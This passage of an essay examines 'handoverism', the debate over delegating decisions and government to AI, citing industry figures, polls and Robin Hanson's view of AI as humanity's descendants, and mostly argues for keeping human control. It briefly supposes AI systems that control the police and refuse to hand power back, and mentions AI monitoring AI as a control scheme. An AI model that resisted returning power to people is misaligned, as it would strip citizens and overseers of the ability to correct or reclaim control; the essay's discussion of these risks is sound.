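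Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and finds other leaders at Anthropic more explicit. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the post consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. The remarks Mills quoted show that Amodei would delegate some very serious decisions, but not that he wants AI to govern, and what unnamed employees believe is a separate question.

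Executives at Anthropic's rivals sided with human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual one a "terrible idea". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, answered that such executives repeat slogans without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He had a point, since Meta and OpenAI were both selling agents to the public that make decisions for their users.

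#### From tasks to government

People who favour delegation often start from self-driving cars. They argue that once accident figures show that software drives more safely than people, people should drive much less. This argument works for cars because everyone agrees what a crash is, crashes can be counted, and the passenger still chooses the destination. A government also has to choose its goals, and people disagree about what those should be.

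The line between doing a task and governing is therefore less clear than it looks in Amodei's examples. An AI system that assigns hospital beds is doing a task, but if a thousand such systems also set bail, allocate school places and set electricity prices, they are doing much of what a government does. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within a couple of decades nobody will understand finance or politics any more. Voters could then keep all their formal powers without knowing how to use them.

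Some people would accept an open handover, in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. Teslo (2026) calls this view "handoverism" in *Handing over humanity*. She cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own course and humanity's if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what was good for them. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that and when the rest of humanity would have consented.

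Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but he thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is worse or unstable. The instability comes from competition. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon observed that organisations which gave more of themselves over to AI have tended to succeed, whatever their original goals. Boaz Barak, who thinks people should keep control, proposes using trusted AI systems to monitor and contain the others. Mowshowitz says this would also require a limit on the speed of AI progress, which Barak does not know how to set.

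Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that any of this is inevitable. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that anyone who had expected AI to displace people would have predicted far more unemployment by now, given what AI can already do. The lower unemployment is evidence that institutions change slowly, but it isn't evidence about companies that need no people. Ball conceded that if such companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

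Most Americans do not want to hand control to AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 adults, in which 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In another poll, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers may predict votes better than daily habits. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so. Similarly, people who oppose AI rule may still let an AI agent do their shopping.

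#### Could people take the decisions back?

A company or a ministry could find out how much it depends on AI by switching the AI off for a month, much as the 1964 drought tested the Ju/'hoansi. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic's engineers could presumably still write it themselves, though much more slowly, but people who joined later and never had to might not be able to.

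If people handed over decisions to AI, they, their families and their descendants would survive physically, and some might keep their jobs. But they would lose their autonomy unless they could still overrule the AI and knew enough to judge when they should. Each step might be voluntary for whoever took it, but competitors would feel pressure to follow, and citizens who voted against AI government would have to live under it anyway. People can easily take decisions back while an AI agent only books flights. This gets harder as their skills fade, and it becomes impossible if AI systems control the police and refuse to hand power back.

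### Counting AI as humanity's descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson argues that future AI systems are "literally our descendants", so it is a mistake to fear them as alien rivals. The phrase "mind children" comes from the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky.

*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* sets out the broad theory of selection behind Hanson's argument. Things spread if they cause similar things to exist later, with the same tendency to do so. Hanson calls the later things descendants, whether or not they carry DNA. For at least 10,000 years, he argues, human behaviour has evolved mainly through culture. AI systems are now inheriting that culture, including friendship, music, markets and law, and will tend to pass it on to the systems they build. Evolution made living things wary of rivals that exist at the same time, but indulgent towards descendants,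 even strange ones. Hanson thinks this indulgence should extend to human-level AI, because it did not yet exist when he wrote.

Hanson compares this to banning people from leaving Earth for fear that settlers in space would one day outnumber those on Earth and kill them. He grants that it may make sense to take sides once both groups exist. Until then, he thinks, the settlers are some of our descendants, with no less claim on us than the others.

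Readers of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that calling something a descendant does not settle whether people should care about it. Parents love their children because of who they are and how they came to know them, not because a theory of selection classifies them as offspring. By Hanson's definition, a computer virus is a descendant of its author, and a pebble that somebody kicks into other pebbles counts as a descendant too. He accepts this, and says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, need our support, are likely to spread widely and do the least harm to our other descendants.

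That last condition weakens his conclusion, because an AI economy that priced people's grandchildren out of land and food would harm other descendants about as badly as possible. Parents already have a stake in the rivalry, even if the AI systems do not exist yet. The comparison with space also leaves out that the settlers would be human, with the same needs and feelings as the people they left behind. One reader thought AI minds would be so unlike ours that they "might as well be alien invaders".

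Hanson's case is stronger as a warning against expecting the future to resemble the present. Human values have changed a lot since 1500 and would probably keep changing without AI. Few people think their ancestors should have had the power to prevent those changes. But this is a reason to give later generations some freedom, and it applies to human generations too.

A few people go further and would accept the end of humanity if something better replaced it. Musk has said that if superintelligence spread to the stars, humanity would have succeeded as its "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main one. Teslo, who reports this, does not think the view is common.

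If AI inherited the world in this way, humanity would persist at most through descendants in Hanson's sense of the word. This would be close to the reverse of what happened in the Philippines, where forager peoples lost their languages but still have children. AI would have the languages and perhaps the songs, but there would be no human children to learn them. Hanson's view does not require anyone to die, but it includes no protection for the people, their livelihood or their autonomy.

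Most people would not have chosen this either. A few companies decide what AI systems inherit, and anyone who accepted extinction on humanity's behalf would be accepting it for everybody else's children. If people came to regard AI as their offspring but survived, they could still change their minds, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.
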